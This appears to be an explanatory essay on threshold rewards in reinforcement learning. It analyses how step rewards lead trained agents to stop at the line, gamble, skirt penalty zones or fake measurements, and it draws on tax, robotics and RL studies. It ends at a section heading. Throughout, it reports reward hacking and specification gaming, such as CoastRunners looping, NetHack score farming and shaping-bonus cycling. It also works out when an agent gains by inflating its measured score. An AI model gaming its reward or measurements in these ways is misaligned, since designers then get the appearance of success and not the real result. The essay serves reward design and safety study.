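# Threshold rewards and the unintended incentives they give learned policies

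## Threshold rewards and the terms needed to discuss them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A threshold reward (or step reward) jumps when a measured quantity crosses a fixed value. It is often flat on one or both sides of that value, and on a flat side, doing slightly better or worse doesn't change the reward unless the quantity crosses the value.

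A program that draws a box around the main object in a photograph is usually judged by overlap, which is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave one version of such a program a reward of 1 when the overlap exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and gave another version the overlap itself as its reward. Both versions passed 0.5 on about 78% of images. The first version passed 0.75 on only 30% of images, against about 63% for the second, and passed 0.9 on 2%, against 39%. A third version, with the reward cut-off raised to 0.75, matched the second at 0.75 but still fell behind it at 0.9, with 24% against 39%.

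The difference in results seems to come from the reward. The researchers' training method for continuous rewards is identical to their pass/fail method when a reward takes only two values, and extra attempts per image during training did not eliminate the difference. Under the 0.5 cut-off, boxes with overlaps of 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same reward. That range is a flat region, a set of outcomes that all receive the same reward, so improving a box within it does not increase the reward.

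Depending on the task, a threshold can lead a trained program to stop just past it, give up below it, gamble to get over it, cross it repeatedly, or keep well away from it. In other tasks the threshold does no harm, or even helps.

### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical setting for this is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. For example, in a water tank that holds 10 units, the state is the water level. Every hour a controller picks one of two actions, pump on or pump off. The transition rule gives the next state, which is one unit higher if the pump runs and one unit lower if it doesn't. (With an unreliable pump, the rule would give a probability for each possible next level.) "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier levels or actions. The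 reward is 1 for every hour that ends with the level at 8 or above, minus 0.2 if the pump ran during that hour.

The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. It enters through the return, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines in the usual way as the discounted sum of rewards:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

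A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness, and reinforcement learning aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. Suppose the tank starts at level 6, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and only three hours count. Never pumping gives a return of 0, while always pumping takes the level to 7, 8 and 9 and gives rewards of −0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, for a return of −0.2 + 0.72 + 0.648, or about 1.17. The first hour's reward is negative, so pumping is worthwhile only because the return includes the later hours. If only one hour counted, the best policy from level 6 would be to leave the pump off.

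The tank also has a threshold reward. Apart from pumping costs, the reward is no higher at level 7 than when the tank is empty, and no higher at level 10 than at level 8.

### Wrong targets, exploited targets and failed learning

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, the true objective, so they train on a measurable stand-in, the proxy reward. Three different things can then go wrong, and people tend to call all of them "reward hacking".

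Misspecification is a property of the reward itself, so a reward can be misspecified even if nobody ever trains a program on it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a reward as misspecified to the extent that it fails to match the designer's actual preferences. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, misspecification occurs whenever the proxy fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. On a natural reading, the survey's definition covers many threshold rewards. A 0.5 cut-off gives the 0.99 box and the 0.51 box the same reward, so it is misspecified for a designer who prefers the 0.99 box. But the same formula is a good specification for a designer who only needs to know roughly where the dog is in the picture. So one can't tell from the formula alone whether a threshold reward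 is misspecified.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute it to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. A reward that has seemed fine for years can therefore fail when someone trains a stronger program on it.

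*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, but outscored human players by 20% on average. The reward had no threshold, since each hit added points, so the case illustrates gaming in general but isn't evidence about steps in particular.

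*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case from the programmer Peter Whidden in which the threshold did matter. To get a program to explore the world of the video game *Pokémon Red*, Whidden rewarded it whenever the screen differed by more than a set amount from every screen in its memory. The program left the first room quickly but got stuck in the starting town, at a spot where animated water, flowers and walking people kept combining into screens that counted as new. The form of the reward suited its purpose, but the threshold was too low. When Whidden raised it, the repeated rewards stopped and the program went on to explore the rest of the map.

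The box-drawing program is a less clear case. The survey reports a stricter definition of reward hacking, under which optimising the proxy must make true performance worse. The program with the 0.5 cut-off presumably drew better boxes after training than before, though not as good as it could have. For anyone who wants tight boxes, that looks like a misspecified reward without much gaming.

Another problem is failure to learn, where the target is right but the optimisation goes wrong. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies this in first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A losing bid earns zero, and a winning bid earns less the higher it is, so the best bid is just above the winning threshold. Even if profit is exactly what the designer cares about, a training update that lowers bids to win more cheaply can push them below the threshold. All losing bids earn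 the same reward, so in the simple one-auction case the reward there doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower the bid.

A designer can usually tell gaming from failed learning by tracking both the proxy reward and an independent measure of the true objective. In gaming, the proxy reward rises while the true objective stalls or falls, whereas in failed learning both do badly.

### Four ways to write a threshold

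In the formulas below, $x$ is the measured quantity, $c$ is the threshold, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The simplest form is a bonus of size $B$ for a level reached:

$$r = B \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \ge c]$$

The tank has one such bonus, with $B = 1$ and $c = 8$. Designers also add these bonuses as reward shaping, meaning extra terms that make a task easier to learn. One kind of shaping, called potential-based, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

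Turning the sign round gives a penalty of size $P$ past a limit:

$$r = -P \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > c]$$

*Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) gives an example from the Proton Synchrotron, an accelerator at the physics laboratory CERN. A program adjusts the phases and voltages that shape the beam and loses 5 points whenever a setting leaves the simulated range.

A tolerance band pays for staying within a distance $h$ of a target value $x_0$:

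$$r = B \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,|x - x_0| \le h\,]$$

Designers often nest several bands. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes sample rewards for DeepRacer, a small self-driving race car used to teach reinforcement learning. One gives 1 if the car is no more than 10% of the track's width from the centre line, 0.5 if no more than 25%, 0.1 if no more than 50%, and 0.001 beyond that.

The fourth form, a step weight, is easier to miss, because the threshold pays nothing by itself. It changes how much some other term $u$ counts:

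$$r = w(x)\,u, \qquad w(x) = \begin{cases} w_1 & \text{if } x \le c \\ w_2 & \text{if } x > c \end{cases}$$

Another DeepRacer sample multiplies the centre-line reward by 0.8 whenever the steering angle exceeds 15 degrees. The jump at the threshold is $(w_2 - w_1)\,u$, so its size depends on the centre-line reward $u$. Steering too hard reduces the reward by 0.2 near the centre line but by only 0.02 in the outermost band on the track, although steering may well matter most when the car is about to leave the track.

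A step weight can also cause misweighting, one of three kinds of reward misspecification described in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions, for instance by putting too much emphasis on commuting time and too little on the hard acceleration that raises emissions. The other two kinds of misspecified proxy measure the wrong quantity for a concept, or measure the right one over too narrow an area. If the designer's real priorities are the same on both sides of the threshold, at least one of the two weights must be wrong.

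When one of the two weights is zero, the step weight becomes a gate, a condition that must hold before another term counts toward the reward. Ramasubramanian and colleagues used a gate to train a language model to speed up computer programs. The reward was the speed-up over the original program if the new version passed every test, and zero otherwise.

### Notches and kinks

Some thresholds make the reward jump, while others leave it continuous and change only its slope. Tax economists call the first kind a notch and the second a kink. A higher tax rate that applies only to income above a limit creates a kink, because a person who earns one pound over the limit pays a few extra pence. A benefit that disappears entirely at the limit creates a notch, because the same extra pound can cost the person hundreds of pounds.

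The same goes for rewards. Suppose the tank's designer worries about overflow. A flat penalty of 5 once the level passes 9 is a notch: at a level of 9.01 it costs the full 5. A penalty of 5 per unit of excess,

$$r = -5 \cdot \max(0,\; x - 9)$$

is a kink, and at 9.01 it costs 0.05. One can also read that second formula as a step weight, which switches from 0 to −5 on the excess $x - 9$. It produces no jump because the excess is zero exactly where the weight switches. In general, a step weight makes a notch when the term it multiplies is not zero at the threshold, and a kink (at most) when it is.

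The reward can vary on either side of a notch. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also trained models to click on a particular button or menu in a screenshot. Their reward adds 1 for landing inside the target to a term that grows smoothly as the click nears the target's centre. The total therefore jumps by 1 at the target's edge, and it rises towards the centre both inside and outside the target.

### Why designers use thresholds

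Often the requirement itself is pass or fail. A program that gives wrong answers quickly is useless, so a gate that requires passing every test matches what the designer wants quite well. Smoothing the gate so that a program failing a few tests earned only a little less would move the reward away from the true objective.

Success is also easier to check than quality. Software can confirm that a player has won a game far more easily than it can measure how well a losing player was doing. But success may be too rare for a program to learn from. Dharna and colleagues describe this problem in *NetHack*, a notoriously hard dungeon game in which victory is simple to detect but almost never happens. Researchers commonly train programs on the game's score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring programs gamed the score by staying on the early levels to kill monsters, making no progress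 towards winning.

Deliberately ignoring small differences may also help. Much language model training relies on a reward model, a second program that has learned to score answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are oversensitive. They give different scores to answers of equal quality, so the policy is trained to pursue meaningless differences. Grouping the scores into a few levels creates flat regions, and the study reports that this led to better policies. However, its experiments used a single base model, and it warns that coarser scores may slow learning.

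Stepwise rewards can also speed up learning. In the CERN work, training with a stepwise reward reached the optimum faster than training with comparable continuous rewards. The stepwise reward gave 100 for hitting the target, which also ended the attempt. Before that, it gave a penalty at each time step, which was fixed within each distance band and smaller in bands closer to the target. I would not generalise far from this, because the researchers tuned most of the thresholds by trial and error for their own machine.

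AWS says that a DeepRacer reward with a single band, which is 1 anywhere safely inside the track's borders, is easy to program but likely to take longer to converge. The two accounts are consistent if the benefit comes from having several bands, since the differences in reward between them indicate which direction is better, while a single band indicates only whether the learner is inside it.

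## What a perfect optimiser does with a step in its reward

A perfect optimiser is an agent that knows the reward formula and the consequences of every action, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Considering one lets a designer study the incentives a reward creates separately from how fast a program learns. No trained program is a perfect optimiser, but working out what one would do shows which behaviour a better learner would move towards. For simple threshold rewards, this takes little more than school algebra.

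### Stopping at the line and giving up below it

Suppose an agent chooses the quality $x$ of a piece of work, from 0 to 1. It earns 10 if the quality is at least 0.8, and its effort costs $kx^2$, where $k$ is larger for harder tasks:

$$R(x) = 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \ge 0.8] - kx^2$$

The agent's best choice is either to do nothing or to stop at exactly 0.8. Any other amount of effort lowers its reward without earning anything extra. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, and stopping at 0.8 gives $10 - 0.64k$. On an easy task with $k=5$, stopping at 0.8 gives 6.8, so the agent does that. On a hard task with $k=20$, it would give −2.8, so the agent doesn't start. The switch comes at $k = 10/0.64 = 15.625$.

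Under a linear reward of $10x$ with the same effort cost, the optimiser's best choice is $x = 5/k$, or 1 if $5/k$ is above 1.

| Difficulty $k$ | Best quality, step reward | Best quality, linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 15.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 15.7 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.25 |

The linear reward gets better work on the easiest and hardest tasks. Between $k=6.25$ and $k=15.625$ the step does better, because the agent loses the whole reward of 10 if it falls short. A designer whose tasks mostly lie in that range could reasonably keep the step, but one with a wide mix of tasks should expect the agent to abandon some of them.

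The third and fourth rows differ by less than 1% in difficulty, yet the step agent's choice drops from 0.8 to 0. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on training language models, proves a general version of this. The proof starts with a reward under which two actions tie for best, then adds an arbitrarily small amount to the reward for one of them. That action is now the only best one, so a policy that had picked the other must switch. Ties can happen under any reward, but a step can make the tied choices as far apart as 0.8 and 0.

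Tax economists have worked out the same kind of choice for whole populations, because tax schedules have many thresholds. They call the result bunching, an excess of outcomes just on the rewarded side of a threshold. The review *Bunching* (2016) traces it to the kinks and notches introduced above.

In *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022) set out the standard model, in which people differ in ability and weigh income against the effort of earning it. With the model's elasticity (its measure of how strongly people respond to tax) set to 1, a person of ability 105 would earn 105 if there were no tax. If everyone who earns more than 100 must pay a flat fee of 0.5, earning 105 is worth 52.0 to this person after subtracting the fee and the effort, while earning exactly 100 is worth 52.4, so they cut back to 100. Everyone with an ability between 100 and about 110.5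 does the same, and nobody earns between 100 and 110.5. The fee is about half a percent of income, but the range of incomes it empties is about twenty times as wide as the fee. This happens because working slightly less than their ideal amount leaves people only very slightly worse off, so even a small fee is enough to make them cut back.

A 10% tax on only the income above 100 creates a kink in the reward. People with abilities from 100 to about 111 still choose exactly 100, but someone of ability 112 now earns 100.8. The kink causes bunching at 100 but leaves no gap above it, so a gap just past a threshold is a good sign that the reward itself jumps there.

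### Gambling to get over the line

Often an agent can't fix the outcome but can choose how variable it is. Let quality follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The chance of reaching 0.8 is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-0.8}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With a mean of 0.7, a careful method with a spread of 0.05 passes 2.3% of the time, and a wild method with a spread of 0.2 passes 30.9% of the time. With a mean of 0.9, the same switch from careful to wild cuts the pass rate from 97.7% to 69.1%. One reward formula thus favours risk below the line and caution above it. Under a linear reward the spread wouldn't matter at all.

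The agent will also accept lower average quality in exchange for more variance. A wild method with a mean of only 0.4 passes as often as the careful one with a mean of 0.7, since both means are two standard deviations below the threshold of 0.8. The agent will therefore prefer any wild method with a mean above 0.4, though the work may be much worse on average.

The best attitude to risk can change partway through a task. Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, study policies that maximise the chance of the total reward reaching a target, and give a two-round example. The first round adds or subtracts 1 with equal chances. In the second, the agent either takes a sure 0 or gambles on an even chance of +1 or −2. The target is a total of at least 0. An agent that always takes the sure 0 or always gambles reaches the target half the time. An agent that gambles only after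 losing the first round reaches it 75% of the time. This policy has the highest chance of success, but its average total is −0.25, against 0 for always playing safe, because the gamble loses 0.5 on average.

The agent must track its running total to play this way, because everything else about its situation is the same after a win as after a loss. Xu and Mannor also prove that finding the best policy for such a target is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A real learner may therefore choose much worse gambles than a perfect optimiser would.

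The best policy for a threshold reward can be extreme, as a result from gambling shows. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) restates a theorem by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage about a gambler who wants to reach a fixed sum and has no time limit. If each even-money bet wins half the time or less, the gambler should always bet as much as possible, up to the amount still needed. If each bet wins half the time or more, the smallest possible bets are best. Suppose the gambler has 100 dollars and needs 200. When bets win 40% of the time, staking everything at once succeeds 40% of the time, while betting a dollar at a time practically never does, because the house's advantage adds up over many bets. When bets win 60% of the time, one-dollar bets make success almost certain but take 500 rounds on average.

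With a deadline, large bets are again the best choice, even at good odds. Ekhad and Zeilberger give a formula for the best stake when only a set number of rounds remain. Following it in the 60% game with 100 dollars gives a 60% chance of success with one round left and only 64.8% with three. An agent below its threshold near the end of a timed task is in much the same position.

Biologists have studied a version of this problem in which the threshold is starvation. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes experiments in which small birds called yellow-eyed juncos chose between a steady feeder and a variable one with the same average. They preferred the variable feeder when short of energy and the steady one when they had energy to spare. The paper also describes a later refinement of this idea, that an animal very short of energy or very well supplied should be indifferent to risk.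 This is consistent with the formula above, which gives even the wild method only about a 0.003% chance of passing when the mean is 0. The evidence from animals is mixed, though. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risk when travel between food patches was quick and were merely indifferent to it when travel was slow. I would trust the arithmetic more as a guide to what the threshold rewards than as a prediction of what a given learner does.

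### Progress that lowers the reward

A step weight can lower the reward for better work, even when the improvement takes no extra effort. Suppose a designer gives quality $q$ a weight of 1 up to 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 beyond that, perhaps so that the agent will turn to other goals once quality is good enough. The reward is 0.8 at $q=0.80$ but 0.405 at $q=0.81$. Perfect work gets a reward of 0.5, the same as work of quality 0.5. An agent that maximises this reward would therefore keep quality at 0.8, even if it could do perfect work with no extra effort.

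Moving the lost weight to another goal doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the reward is $q$ up to a threshold of 0.8 and $0.5q + 0.5z$ beyond it, where $z$ measures the other goal. If $z$ is 0.3, crossing the threshold lowers the reward from 0.8 to about 0.55. Crossing itself raises the reward only if $z$ is above 0.8, and $z$ adds nothing to the reward until the agent has crossed. A change meant to direct effort towards $z$ can therefore keep the agent from pursuing it.

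Jerusalem's property tax had the same structure in 2010. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) reports that flats in one zone were taxed at 40.68 shekels per square metre if they measured up to 120 square metres, and at 54.70 shekels if they were larger. The higher rate applied to the whole flat, so exceeding 120 square metres even slightly added about 1,682 shekels a year to the bill.

The repair is to apply the new weight only to the part above the threshold, as income tax brackets do:

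$$R(q) = \min(q,\,0.8) + 0.5\,\max(0,\; q-0.8)$$

Now 0.81 earns 0.805 and perfect work earns 0.9. Above the threshold, this is the same as adding 0.4 to the halved reward, which takes one line of code. The reward no longer drops at 0.8 and only its slope changes, so the notch has become a kink. If improvement takes effort, some agents will still stop at 0.8, but only those for whom the halved reward for further quality isn't worth the effort. The designer presumably intended this when halving the weight.

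Smoothing the weight doesn't solve the problem here. Suppose the weight falls linearly from 1 at $q=0.8$ to 0.5 at $q=1$. The reward no longer jumps, but a quality of 0.9 earns $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$, which is still less than the 0.8 earned at $q=0.8$. The weight multiplies all of $q$, so lowering it reduces the reward for quality the agent has already achieved. To offset a halved weight, $q$ would have to double from 0.8 to 1.6, but its maximum is 1. A designer who changes a weight should therefore plot the total reward and check that it keeps rising with $q$, because a plot of the weight alone can look reasonable even when the total falls.

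### Skirting a limit

A penalty zone gives an agent a reason to travel along the zone's edge. For example, a robot's reward might be its speed, cut by 80% whenever it comes closer than 2 m to a person. It can pass someone at 2 m with a speed of 10, or take a wider path at 3 m with a speed of 9.5. Neither path triggers the penalty, so the robot takes the faster one and passes at exactly 2 m.

Suppose the true harm falls smoothly with the distance $d$ in metres, as $20e^{-d}$, which is 2.71 at 2 m and 1.00 at 3 m. Speed minus harm gives true values of 7.29 for the close pass and 8.50 for the wide one, so the close pass the robot takes is the worse path. If every extra metre of clearance reduces speed by another 0.5, the best distance is about 3.7 m.

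The incentives are worse inside the 2 m limit. If a corridor forces the robot inside this limit, its reward is a fifth of its speed whether it passes the person at 1.5 m, where the harm is 4.5, or at 0.5 m, where the harm is 12.1. Going faster also increases the reward, so the robot has no incentive to slow down beside the person.

Rewards used in robot research have some of these features. *EmoBipedNav* (2025) trained a two-legged robot to walk among pedestrians and deducted a flat 0.1 from its reward whenever it entered a person's discomfort zone. The zone extended 0.2 m for a happy pedestrian, 0.35 m for a neutral one and 0.5 m for one in a negative mood. To avoid an overcautious policy, the researchers applied the penalty only once per walking step, so a robot already inside one person's zone could enter a second person's without a further penalty in that step. Larger penalties, such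 as 0.6, led to fewer intrusions and longer journeys.

Other designs remove the jump. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the penalty shrinks steadily as the robot moves away from a person and reaches zero at 0.2 m. This does little to stop the robot from skirting the limit, because the reward is the same at 0.2 m as at 2 m. It also does little to discourage slight intrusions, since a robot at 0.19 m loses only 0.005. A designer who wants the robot to stay further away has to extend the penalty beyond 0.2 m.

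It is hard to give a single distance at which the penalty should start. *SocNavGym* (2023) describes a simulator for this kind of robot that offers a similar penalty, starting at 0.6 m by default. The paper argues that a fixed distance can't capture human discomfort because it ignores the social situation, and it favours a measure of discomfort learned from human feedback.

Factories often put the threshold on the robot's speed instead of on a reward. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot runs at full speed when people are far away, slows when they are nearer, and stops when they are close. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 bases the minimum separation on the speeds of the robot and the person, the robot's reaction time and its stopping time. A fixed 2 m limit ignores these factors, so it would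 treat a fast robot at 2 m as no worse than a slow one. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a ramp, in which the permitted speed rises linearly from zero at the inner boundary to full speed at the outer one, so a centimetre either way makes little difference to it.

### Moving the measurement

The agent may find it easier to change the measurement than to change what the designer cares about, or something close to it. Suppose again that a score of at least 0.8 earns a bonus of 10, and that the agent can raise its score without improving the work, losing 1 for each 0.01 it adds. An agent at 0.79 gives up 1 to gain 10. At 0.75 it gives up 5 for the same bonus, at 0.70 it breaks even, and below that it leaves the score alone. Because the bonus is fixed and the loss grows with the distance to the threshold, cheating brings the largest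 net gain in cases just short of it.

Under a linear reward of $10x$, an agent that falsely raised its score by 0.01 would gain 0.1 and lose 1, so no agent would do it. But if it lost only 0.05 for each false 0.01, the linear reward would lead every agent to raise its score all the way to 1. The step would lead only agents below 0.8 to cheat, and only as far as 0.8. A very small loss from cheating is therefore a reason to fix the measurement first, whatever the shape of the reward.

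Slemrod collects tax cases in which people changed how something was classified, so that the tax category no longer matched what it stood for. Some Jerusalem families are said to have bought two adjacent small flats and knocked down the wall between them, so that their one large home was taxed as two small ones. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, and manufacturers came up with a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers.

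Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study what a judge can do about this. In their example, people have scores from 1 to 100 and deserve to pass if their true score is at least 50. Each faked point takes away a third of the value of passing, and people cheat only if they come out ahead, so nobody fakes more than two points. With a pass mark of 50, people at 48 and 49 cheat and pass. With a pass mark of 52, the judge classifies everyone correctly, because a person at 49 would have to fake three points for no net gain. But deserving candidates at 50 and 51 now have to fake their scores too. With one person at each score, their combined loss equals the full value of one pass.

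Braverman and Garg propose making passing random near the threshold. Suppose the judge passes a third of people at 49, two thirds at 50 and everyone from 51 up. One more point then raises the chance of passing by a third, which equals the cost of faking that point, so nobody bothers. The judge makes an average of two thirds of a mistake in total, all at 49 and 50. If a mistake counts the same as a pass, that is less than the waste under the pass mark of 52. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, the most efficient rule never gives people a reason to fake anything.

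They also prove that the remedy works only if the judge can commit to it. Once everybody is honest, the judge would do better to go back to a sharp cut-off at 50, and if people expect that, they will start cheating again. A designer who fixes a reward before training can probably commit more easily than a university that admits students every year. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) develops a related approach, in which the judge announces a set of possible rules and their probabilities, so that people don't know which one to game.

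If the designer draws the threshold at random each time, a trained agent's expected bonus rises gradually over the range of possible thresholds. A ramp, where the bonus itself rises gradually with the score, gives the same expected reward without randomness. The ramp must be wide enough that faking a higher score isn't worthwhile. If the bonus rises from 0 at a score of 0.7 to 10 at 0.9, each 0.01 of score adds 0.5 to the bonus, and any agent that can fake 0.01 while giving up less than 0.5 in reward will do so all the way up the ramp.

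### Imprecise control and uncertain thresholds

These results rest on different assumptions. Stopping exactly at 0.8 requires a known threshold, fine control and a preference for less effort. (Without that preference, everything from 0.8 to 1 would be equally good for the agent.) Gambling requires control over the spread of outcomes but not over the outcome itself. Progress can lower the reward even when effort doesn't matter to the agent, if the agent can tell where the weight changes. Skirting requires some disadvantage to keeping further away, and faking requires a measurement that is easier to move than the real quantity. All the calculations also assume that the reward is given only once. If the designer gives a bonus at every crossing, the agent may cross back and forth to collect it repeatedly.

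Fine control is usually the first assumption to fail. Let the agent aim at a quality $a$ and pay $5a^2$ for the effort, and let the measured result miss the aim by a random normal error. The agent then picks the aim that maximises

$$10\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-0.8}{s}\right) - 5a^2$$

| Standard deviation of the error, $s$ | Best aim | Chance of reaching 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 99.7% |
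| 0.05 | 0.90 | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 95.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 49.8% |

A little noise creates a safety margin, and somewhat more noise widens it. With a great deal of noise the margin disappears, because aiming higher takes more effort but barely changes the odds. The same table applies to an agent that has perfect control but doesn't know the threshold, and believes it to be near 0.8 with an uncertainty of $s$, because its chance of ending up on the right side of the threshold is the same.

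Noise can improve the true outcome. Suppose the robot that skirts people at 2 m controls its distance with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and still loses 0.5 of speed per metre of clearance. It then does best by aiming for about 2.5 m. The true value of the pass rises from 7.29 to roughly 8.1, most of the way to the 8.50 of the 3 m path. If a designer then gave the robot better sensors, it would pass closer to people.

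An agent keeps such a margin only if the penalty makes it worthwhile. If it only has to respect a limit on average, it can aim at the limit itself and breach it about half the time. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), on the control of chemical processes, warns that a policy may meet a constraint in expectation and still be very likely to break it. One answer is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) calls the difference a backoff and sets it to the smallest value that keeps violations rare enough, since a larger one would reduce performance.

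Control can also be coarse without being random. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models taxpayers who know the threshold but can choose only from a few scattered incomes, such as those from the jobs or shifts on offer. With perfect control, a kink produces a spike of people exactly at the threshold, and a notch produces a spike with an empty stretch above it. With scattered options, the spike at a kink spreads into a tent shape, roughly equal on both sides. At a notch, most of the pile-up is below the threshold. Some people remain just above it, where they would be better off earning less, because their other options are further away and even worse. A missing spike therefore doesn't prove that a threshold has no effect, because the agents may just be unable to land exactly on it.

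The size of the jump matters a great deal when the threshold is uncertain. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) compares two fines for a firm that exceeds a legal limit on a harmful activity. Under full damages, the firm pays for all the harm it does, including the part below the limit, which creates a notch. Under incremental damages, it pays only for the harm above the limit, which creates a kink. If the limit is set correctly and the firm knows what it is, both fines lead the firm to comply exactly.

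A firm that doesn't know the limit has two opposing incentives. The chance of escaping the fine encourages it to do more harm. But doing less harm lowers its chance of having to pay at all, which matters a lot when even a slight breach brings a large fine. Under incremental damages, a slight breach costs almost nothing, so only the incentive to do more harm remains.

For example, suppose an activity level $x$ brings the firm a benefit of $4x - x^2$ and does harm of $x^2$, so the best level for society is 1. The firm knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere in a range around 1.

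| Where the limit may lie | Firm's choice, full damages | Firm's choice, incremental damages |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 to 1.75 | 1.06 | 1.22 |

The notch makes the firm too cautious when the limit is moderately uncertain and slightly careless when it is very uncertain. The kink makes the firm careless in both cases. Repairing a step weight by charging only for the excess therefore has a drawback. It removes the drop at the threshold, and with it the agent's reason to keep a margin, which a designer may want near a safety limit.

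Calfee and Craswell derive corrections that keep the advantages of both. In the example, doubling the incremental fine brings the firm's choice back to exactly 1, because the firm has an even chance of escaping the fine when it chooses 1. Alternatively, when the limit lies between 0.75 and 1.25, a fine that starts with a smaller jump of 0.5 for the slightest breach, and then adds the incremental damages, also gives exactly 1. This jump is about half the size of the full one, and a different range would need a different jump. Using these corrections requires knowing how uncertain the agent is, which may be hard to find out for a trained policy.

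### When a step is the right reward

Sometimes the true objective also has a step. Xu and Mannor give the example of driving to the airport to catch a plane that is about to leave. Arriving before the gate closes matters much more than the average journey time. A driver who is running late should take the risky short cut, even if it is slower on average, and a driver with time to spare should take the dependable road. Arriving even earlier brings no benefit, and missing the plane by two minutes is about as bad as missing it by twenty. It is therefore sensible to stop improving once the threshold is met, gamble when short of it and give up when it is out of reach. A driver trained with a smooth reward for shorter journeys would miss more planes.

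A step also makes sense for physical contact, because a collision differs in kind from a near miss. Discomfort has no such natural boundary. The navigation reward whose deduction shrinks to zero at 0.2 m has a step at 0.01 m, where the deduction jumps from 0.095 to 0.25 because the robot has hit someone.

Many thresholds exist for convenience. The American tax on cars with high fuel consumption rises in steps as the miles-per-gallon rating falls, but Slemrod points out that the social benefit of fuel economy "is certainly not a step function". Slemrod concludes that tax notches are worse for welfare than smooth schedules unless they save administrative cost or make the tax easier to notice. In training, rough counterparts to these benefits are easy-to-run pass/fail checks and the faster learning in the CERN work.

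A designer can test a threshold by asking how much they value improvements on each side of it. If improving from 0 to 0.79 is worthless to them, and so is improving from 0.8 to 1, a step at 0.8 accurately reflects what they value.

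## Reward shaping theory: when a threshold bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Many threshold bonuses are a form of reward shaping. They give a small reward for passing a milestone on the way to a distant goal. Such a bonus can change the best policy even when the milestone is on the way to the goal. Potential-based shaping, mentioned in the first section, leaves the best policy unchanged.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

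Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program therefore rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

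Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step to the right. A step right now gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so going right and back gives a total of 1. With no discounting, the agent can repeat this indefinitely and collect far more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step left, going right and back gives −2, as it did before the shaping.

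The same problem occurs with modern learning methods. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, to cross a small grid. In 20 of their runs, the agent received a bonus for every step closer to the goal and no deduction for moving away, and it did not learn the task in any of them. The researchers calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever would earn about 2.0 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal would earn less than 1.

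### A bonus for every crossing

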